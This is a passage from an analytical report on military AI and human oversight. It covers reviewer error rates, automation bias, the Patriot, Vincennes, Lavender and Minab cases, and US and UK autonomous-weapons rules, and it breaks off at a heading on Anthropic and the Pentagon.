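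Military training may explain the difference, but the study does not prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public sample, and all came from one country. They also answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice results but cannot adjust for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it to only some cadets, chosen at random.

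Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. That could be true in service if the tests covered the conditions of use. But in the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were trusting a label that had no bearing on whether the recommendation was right.

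People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding their combat system's correct identification. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates the groups' distrust, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. The count seems to include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to switch. Giving 236 cadets AI advice in 44 per cent of five easier rounds would produce about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the count.

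### When human review makes a task safer

If a reviewer never overturns a correct answer, the error rate of the person and machine together is

joint error rate = machine's error rate × chance that the person misses the error

If a machine gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 0.5 per cent of cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent leaves 3 per cent wrong, six times as many, although both formally approve every case.

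Real reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers, which adds a second term:

final error rate = (machine's error rate × share of errors missed) + (share of correct answers × chance of overturning one)

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct answers the reviewer overturns | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | None | 0.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | None | 3 per cent |
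| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | About 5.3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 60 per cent | None | 0.6 per cent |

The fourth reviewer catches nine errors in ten but still leaves more errors than the machine makes alone, because review reduces the total only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. Safety also depends on the kind of error. Wrongly rejecting a strike on a launcher lets the launcher escape, but wrongly approving a strike on a bus kills its passengers. For strikes, it therefore makes sense to accept many wrong rejections to prevent one wrong approval. The same habit would be dangerous in missile defence, where a wrong rejection can let a missile through.

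The last row shows why a more accurate machine may not improve the result. The machine's error rate is a fifth of that in the first row, but slightly more errors get through because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

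The West Point result gives only a lower limit for the share of machine errors that reviewers miss. The 8.3 per cent covers cadets who switched to the machine's wrong answer, but not those who had already made the same mistake and so agreed with it. If the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a miss rate of 8.3 per cent would leave about 0.4 per cent of cases wrong after review. If cadets had already made the machine's mistake in a further 20 per cent of the trials with wrong advice, they would have missed about 28 per cent of its errors, which would leave about 1.4 per cent of cases wrong.

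Two features of the experiment probably make supervision look easier than it is in military use. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a military reviewer often sees the machine's answer first. The researchers also assigned the wrong recommendations at random, so clear pictures were as likely to get one as confusing pictures. A real classifier will tend to err on camouflaged or half-hidden objects, which people also find difficult. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of randomly planted errors might catch only 40 per cent of these harder ones. The miss rate in the formula therefore has to come from tests on the machine's actual errors, or on planted errors that are equally hard to catch.

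The experiment also covers only wrong advice, not cases in which a system fails to give an alert.

### Time pressure, workload and training

Where rules require human judgment, commanders can influence how many errors the reviewer catches, partly through the time they allow for each case. Suppose that 5 per cent of a machine's recommendations are wrong, and that a proper 30-second check catches 90 per cent of these errors while a glance catches 20 per cent. At 120 recommendations an hour, one reviewer can check them all properly, leaving 0.5 per cent wrong, or 0.6 errors an hour. At 480 an hour, the reviewer can properly check at most a quarter. Even if glancing at the rest took no time, about 3.1 per cent would still be wrong, or 15 errors an hour, 25 times as many as at the slower pace.

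Additional reviewers could restore the original rate, but armies often buy such systems to reduce staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using Maven, a targeting support system, performed comparably to an earlier targeting cell with more than 2,000. That is an impressive gain in speed and labour, but showing that the system is safe would also require knowing what share of wrong nominations the 20 people caught at their normal pace.

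The aircraft experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from time pressure, because the harder rounds combined shorter viewing times with more obscured aircraft. A military trial should vary time pressure and image difficulty separately. Analysts could review the same images at 20, 60 and 200 an hour, at the start and the end of a shift, with known errors among them. The results would indicate the fastest pace at which the safety claim still holds, and software could hold back cases that would push analysts beyond it. This works only if the cases can wait without exceeding the correction window.

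Training should give people practice at catching errors as well as information about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it, although the curve compares different people rather than following the same people through a course. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or too demanding. A targeting cell could therefore require analysts to record their own identification before seeing the software's, and then show them the errors they missed. The extra step takes time, so trials have to confirm that it catches more errors than the longer queue creates.

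These methods work best when the reviewer can check the AI's answer against a reference. In the aircraft task, a cadet could compare the wings with a guide. An officer who receives a recommendation to threaten nuclear use has no comparable guide, and testers have no agreed right answers for scoring the officer's decisions. Human approval may still be essential in such cases for legal and political reasons, but nobody can measure how much it reduces the risk.

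## The record of systems used in war

Combat records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because the errors are real. But outsiders often cannot establish what went wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors. Armed forces also rarely publish how often they use a system.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Some of the best public evidence concerns the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. A radar tracks objects, software classifies them, and a crew in a control van supervises the launchers. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers programmed the criteria the software used to classify objects, so its failures are evidence about automation in general, not about software that learns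 from data.

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the signal that asks an aircraft's transponder to identify it as friendly, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

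The RAF's board of inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending fighter could meet them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery lacked one of the two sets of identification codes that it needed to query coalition aircraft.
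- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The published route back to the base did not take the batteries' positions into account.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Following the rules more strictly would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

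Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The RAF board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a rule to wait 20 seconds might have worked if the crew had a minute, but not if they had less than 10 seconds.

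After this loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before the system fired. On 2 April a Patriot nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's explanation that two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that their agreement made the operators increasingly confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives a different account, in which the Patriot system showed a false missile track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries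 were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

A safeguard failed in both versions. In Central Command's version, several operators confirmed one another's mistake. In Hawley's, under the new standby rule, an order to prepare became an order to fire. Scharre cites the Patriot crews as an example of people stopping a weapon from repeating its error, but they can have done so only after the second aircraft was lost.

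### What the tests had left out

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also counted a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one. The board identified three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. The Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack; operation was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. But during 30 days of war, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

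The technical weaknesses had appeared before. The board notes that the identification system had also performed badly in training exercises, and Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying objects. The army assumed that operators would compensate for this, but nobody tested the assumption. The crew and software had therefore not been tested together in conditions with many friendly aircraft, few missiles, broken transponders and poor communications.

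A trial could have covered much of this. Friendly aircraft could have flown the return route with their transponders off, past crews expecting missiles, while testers counted the decisions to fire and blocked the launches.

Enough figures are also available from the war to calculate a failure rate, which is unusual, but the rate depends on what the two mistaken shootdowns are divided by.

| Denominator | Mistaken shootdowns |
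|---|---|
| 11 engagements by American Patriot units | 18 per cent |
| About 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by a battery | Perhaps 1 in a million or fewer |

All three figures describe the same performance. An officer judging whether to trust a decision to fire needs something like the first, while a pilot needs the second. Both are imprecise because they rest on only two failures. If the engagements were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

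The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable one. Even nine successes in nine attempts would only put the failure rate below about 28 per cent. The board recommended giving operators more control, better displays and better training.

Giving operators more control helps only if they have enough information and skill to disagree with the software. Hawley's team took part in a later test of upgraded Patriot software and found that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that cause them, were still far too frequent. He reports that the request to release the upgrade largely ignored the problems with human performance.

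### The Vincennes and automatic guns on ships

In the Patriot incidents, people accepted a system's wrong classification. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes instead misinterpreted correct data when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them and associated it with a military code. The investigators attributed these errors to stress and the expectation of an attack.

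No general rule about whether to trust people or machines would have prevented both kinds of accident. Telling the Vincennes crew to rely more on their displays might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews relied too much on theirs. In both cases, crews had to identify an object in airspace where a mistake could kill friendly forces or civilians.

Guns that defend a ship at close range have a narrower task. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy campaign group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. The Phalanx fires at missiles in roughly the last one or two kilometres of their flight. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds, so waiting for human approval could mean losing the ship.

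Suppose a gun fires automatically only at objects below 100 metres, within 2 kilometres, that are approaching the ship at more than 200 metres per second. The Tornado was at about 5,500 metres, and the Iranian airliner was also far above the limit. The gun could have excluded both by altitude alone, without identifying either. Few civilian or friendly aircraft would meet all these conditions over open sea, and the ship could keep those few away. However, the gun would also fail to fire at a missile that dives from above.

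Mistakes can happen even in this kind of task. In February 1991 a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri. The conditions for using the gun therefore also have to cover where nearby ships are and what decoys they are using.

The comparison shows that limits on automatic fire should use quantities the system measures well, such as height, speed and distance, and should separate targets from nearly everything else in the area. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because friendly aircraft on a normal approach could meet them.

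### Target nomination in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, the army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Some officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

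The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The disagreement is partly about words, because a tool that combines records and ranks people could be called a database or an identification system. It is also about how carefully analysts checked the results, a factual question that only internal records could settle.

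The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses software to help produce targets, including the Gospel, which recommends buildings. Outsiders cannot verify Lavender's error rate, the usual review time or how many of the 37,000 people it reportedly flagged were attacked by the army. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes the claims more credible than a single source would, but they did not publish the sample behind the error rate or the review logs.

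Even if the reported 10 per cent error rate is accurate, it is hard to interpret. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate among similar names would probably lie between about 7 and 14 per cent. That rate could rise if the army later lowered the score needed to mark someone. The staff checked the names against the army's own intelligence, which could contain the same mistakes as the software's data.

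The reported review would do little to reduce this rate. Checking that a target is a man catches the error when the software has marked a woman, but not when it has marked the wrong man. If everyone wrongly marked were a man, the reviewer would miss every error, and the final error rate would still be 10 per cent.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance in Ukraine usually starts after a person has chosen the target. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then keeps the drone on course if jamming or the terrain cuts the radio link.

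The most widely repeated figures come from a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian developer, claims that its guidance module at least doubles a drone's success rate. Neither figure appears to rest on flight records that outsiders can check, and The Fourth Law has a commercial interest in its claim.

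Such an improvement is plausible, because an unguided drone that loses its link will often miss. But the comparison may not be fair. If experienced units received the new modules first, some of the improvement would come from the pilots' skill. Developers may also count only the flights in which the software locked onto a target. A fair trial would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch.

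The figures also show only how often drones hit the chosen target, not how safe they are. At a success rate of 15 per cent, nearly six drones miss for every hit on average, compared with one miss for every three hits at 75 per cent. Fewer misses could mean fewer drones crashing near civilians. But a high hit rate is dangerous if the pilot marked an ambulance by mistake, or if the software switches from a tank to a bus that passes in front of it.

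In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine. The size of the order indicates how widely armed forces may use the technology, but not how many kits have flown or what they hit. Public evidence up to 2026 appears to consist mainly of developers' claims, interviews and selected videos. It supports the claim that terminal guidance can work in combat, but is too limited to establish the rate of wrongful strikes.

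### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) summarised news reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry reportedly blamed a targeting mistake based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

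The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. People involved said the report had been nearly complete for months, although the investigation officially remained open. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

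No published official finding establishes that AI played a role in the US strike that destroyed an Iranian school. The claims about AI come from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg and whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, the targeting support system made by Palantir, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

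According to the officials, the original error was in the intelligence records. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and was later recommended as a target for the first day.

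Several checks then failed or did not take place. The order for a large opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to finalise targets. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have prevented the strike.

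If this account is accurate, people failed to check old data partly because they expected software to warn them. That would be a form of automation bias, caused by the absence of a warning rather than by a wrong recommendation. The account does not describe an AI system mistaking a school for a base or choosing to attack it. It is also an anonymous account of an unpublished report. In a statement carried in an NDTV article on the 2026 targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement does not address whether staff relied on Maven to check their data.

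To establish that AI played a role in the strike, investigators would have to publish what Maven showed about the age of the data, whether an AI feature ranked or recommended the site, and what checks staff skipped because they trusted Maven. They would also need to compare this with how staff handled targets without Maven, because an outdated record copied onto a paper list could have led to the same strike.

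A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, in Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) also examines whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict. Whether it did does not depend on whether AI contributed, so answering one question does not answer the other.

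No official investigation of friendly fire by air defences in the same war appears to be public. The war therefore does not yet show whether armed forces have corrected the problems that the Patriot incidents revealed.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a study for the research organisation CNA, expresses the risks of military AI as operational outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. These are the right outcomes to measure, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times people used the system, which armed forces usually keep secret. Minab does not establish that American targeting fails once in 1,000 strikes, because the first day's other strikes may include errors that nobody has discovered or published.

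The cases that become known are also not a random sample. An error is more likely to become public if it kills many people, leaves witnesses or destroys an allied aircraft. The number of known errors is roughly

known errors = uses × error rate × chance that an error becomes known

Suppose armed forces use each of two systems 10,000 times. The first makes 10 errors, and the public learns of half of them, or 5. The second makes 100 errors in remote areas, and the public learns of 2 per cent of them, or 2. The second system looks safer although it makes ten times as many errors.

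Successes and near misses go unreported too. An analyst who rejects a mistaken nomination prevents a strike that would have made the news. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots almost fired on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews in that war did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because they worried that the devices might disrupt the system, so nobody can count the near misses reliably. A person familiar with Maven told Bloomberg that new checks added after Minab had already caught some anomalies, but nobody can calculate how well the checks work without knowing how many targets the software checked and how many faults it missed.

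To calculate a useful rate, an armed force would need to record:

- every use of the system, including cases in which it recommended nothing or a person stopped the action;
- the software version, the conditions, the recommendation and its supporting data;
- what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the person decided;
- what the object or person actually was, according to investigators who did not rely only on the original intelligence;
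- the harm that followed, including harm discovered later.

Investigators could draw 300 strikes at random from the complete log, including apparent successes, and investigate only those. If they found 15 wrong targets, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 8 per cent. The armed force could publish that result without revealing how many strikes it had made. To learn how often the system misses real targets, investigators would also have to sample cases in which it recommended nothing.

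For some people nominated as targets, investigators would be unable to determine whether the software was right. If they found 15 wrong targets among the 300 and could not resolve another 60 cases, the error rate in the sample would be between 5 and 25 per cent. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give a single figure of about 6 per cent, but would assume that the software was wrong as often in those cases as in the rest.

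## National rules on permitted uses, and audits of them

Governments lack failure rates from combat, so they control military AI mainly through rules on who must approve a use and which tests must come first. The American rules are the most detailed of those made public, and they cover weapons much more closely than the software that helps people choose targets.

### How the American directive divides weapons

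The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban these systems, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify which levels are appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the first version, from 2012, did not require a human in the loop.

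Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A missile that follows four tanks an operator has marked in a column is semi-autonomous, but one sent to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group. A Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked would count as semi-autonomous, even if software steers it for the last kilometre.

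An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at first and the one for acquisition later. Four uses are exempt from this review:

| Exempt use | Permitted targets | Human role | Limit on force |
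|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Those an operator has selected | Selects the targets | None beyond the ordinary rules |
| Defending occupied bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Equipment | Supervises and can stop the weapon | Local defence |
| Defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Equipment | Supervises and can stop the weapon | Defence of the vehicle or vessel |
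| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming | Equipment | No supervision required | No lethal or physical attack |

All four exemptions restrict the permitted targets, and each also requires either a human role or a limit on force. A weapon that selects people as targets on its own always needs senior review, even if it is non-lethal.

These limits resemble the ones that make automatic guns on ships easier to justify, but they do not guarantee safety. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would fit the second exemption, since it defends troops against missiles under human supervision, yet Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to attack, not on how often it mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The fourth exemption also does not account for the enemy's response to jamming, which the enemy could mistake for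 the start of an attack in a crisis.

### Tests, changes and waivers

Exempt weapons and those bought through fast-track programmes must still pass tests. Developers must check the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must probe its cyber defences repeatedly. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram it with new data. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in it or its surroundings that call for more tests.

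The directive also requires something close to an operating envelope. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or request an operator's input. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Moving a radar-hunting drone from open sea to a coastal city would probably require a new review. It is less clear whether a monthly software update would, even if it made the drone much worse at recognising one kind of ship.

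The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that suits the consequences of hitting something by mistake. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. One group of officials could therefore accept a weapon that makes one mistaken attack in every 1,000 uses, another group could reject it, and both would have followed the directive.

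The independent testing office sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. Hegseth's 2025 order to cut the office removed all but one of its senior executive posts, according to Defense News. This left fewer people to check compliance with the written requirements, which did not change.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so a weapon that skips the review should still undergo tests. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The notice would include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, and could have a classified annex.

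Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, and that an official declined to say in January 2023 whether any had. The lack of known reviews could mean that developers avoided autonomous weapons, that they designed them to fit the exemptions, or that the reviews took place in secret. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, wrote that it was the first major revision since 2012.

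### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

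Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the update changes. The memorandum gives only a general direction. According to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems "that respect the chain of command". If the right officer had authorised its use, a weapon could meet that requirement and still hit the wrong target.

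Senator Ruben Gallego objected to how quickly the Pentagon planned to change its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he doubted that the Pentagon had analysed how quick changes might endanger its own troops. His most original concern is that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, and that the ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger. His scenario is a good reason to include deliberate deception in tests.

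Others want the update to cover more systems. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a separate program that ranks targets for a person to approve can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would address a gap suggested by accounts of the Minab strike, in which the reported errors arose long before anyone launched a missile. But targeting software changes far more often than a missile does. If three senior officials had to approve every version, they would either delay useful corrections or sign without reading. They could instead approve a declared task and leave smaller changes to testers, as long as someone defined in advance which changes count as small.

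Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The published milestones include nominating a commander and creating careers in robotics, but not a date for the new weapons rules.

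### AI that initiates actions

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified but unpublished document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

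In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. But the assurance does not define "critical" or commit the Pentagon to keeping its current practice.

Whether a person must approve each strike or only monitor the system matters most when that person falls behind. Suppose a system proposes 240 strikes an hour, 5 per cent of them wrong, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. One person can check 120 an hour. If every strike needs approval, the other 120 wait, but if the system acts unless someone stops it, they go ahead unchecked, including about 6 wrong ones.

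The doctrine acknowledges some of this danger. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Under the doctrine, AI would also compare data from several sources to confirm that information is correct. That could have helped at Minab, where a check against public maps might have revealed the school. Such checks would be a safer first use of AI than AI-initiated strikes, because a false warning takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

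The doctrine does not approve any weapon. A weapon that chose and attacked its own targets under human monitoring would still need senior review under the 2023 directive, unless it fitted one of the exemptions for defence or non-lethal force.

### The 2024 list of prohibited uses and its replacement

For AI outside weapons, the Biden administration took a different approach, sorting uses by task. In October 2024 it issued a national security memorandum on AI (text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*) and a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework prohibited some uses, such as inferring a person's religion from biometric data alone, and kept a human in the loop for presidential decisions on nuclear weapons.

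One entry set conditions instead of a complete ban. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after testing it rigorously for that use, and only with trained people overseeing it. Much like an assurance case, the entry named the task and the evidence needed for it. But it set no number for "rigorous" testing, so each agency could decide for itself how many tests were enough.

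A second category, high-impact uses, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences, such as identifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and provide human oversight, though their chief AI officers could grant waivers. The "principal basis" wording left out software that influences a strike without being the main reason for it, as when staff skip a check because they expect the software to warn them about old data.

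The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced this approach. According to Mondaq (2026), the new memorandum rescinds the 2024 one and requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. These prohibitions protect Americans' civil liberties and don't address combat tasks.

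Many of the details depend on documents that the memorandum ordered. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a new policy for governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop a joint risk strategy and standard testing methods. An American headquarters has only the general standard, the law of war and its own procedures to guide casualty estimates, unless the new policy restores the old conditions on them.

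EPIC, a privacy organisation, regards the change as a loss of protection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together and builds the government's own capacity to test AI, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The four adjectives alone are not enough for a tester to decide when a system fails, but the new test methods could be stricter than the 2024 framework if they state sample sizes, conditions and limits on error.

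A published list of prohibitions can also be weak if an official can waive them. The Department of Homeland Security still has a list, but its chief AI officer can now waive any entry by recording the reasons, provided the exception is lawful and consistent with government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

### The British alternative

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, classifies projects by ethical risk rather than by type of weapon. Teams assess the risk and assign the class, and higher classes need more senior approval, up to the top of the ministry for the most serious cases. The directive covers AI throughout defence, including logistics and software that recommends targets.

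A British version of Maven would therefore fall under the same directive as a missile, whereas in the United States it can fall outside the weapons rules. The British approach also suits systems whose use changes. If planners begin using a supply tool to choose targets, the risk changes even though nobody has built a weapon.

But the risk class is a judgment, and a team that underestimates the risk also reduces the scrutiny its project receives. American exemptions are easier to check, since an auditor can see whether a weapon targets only equipment and whether an operator can stop it. American programmes must also document why a weapon is exempt. Combining the two rules would work better than using either alone. Certain fixed features would automatically place a system in a high-risk class, and a risk assessment would classify everything else.

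The ministry's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under either one, officials could accept a person approving each target in one setting and only setting the area and duration in another.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

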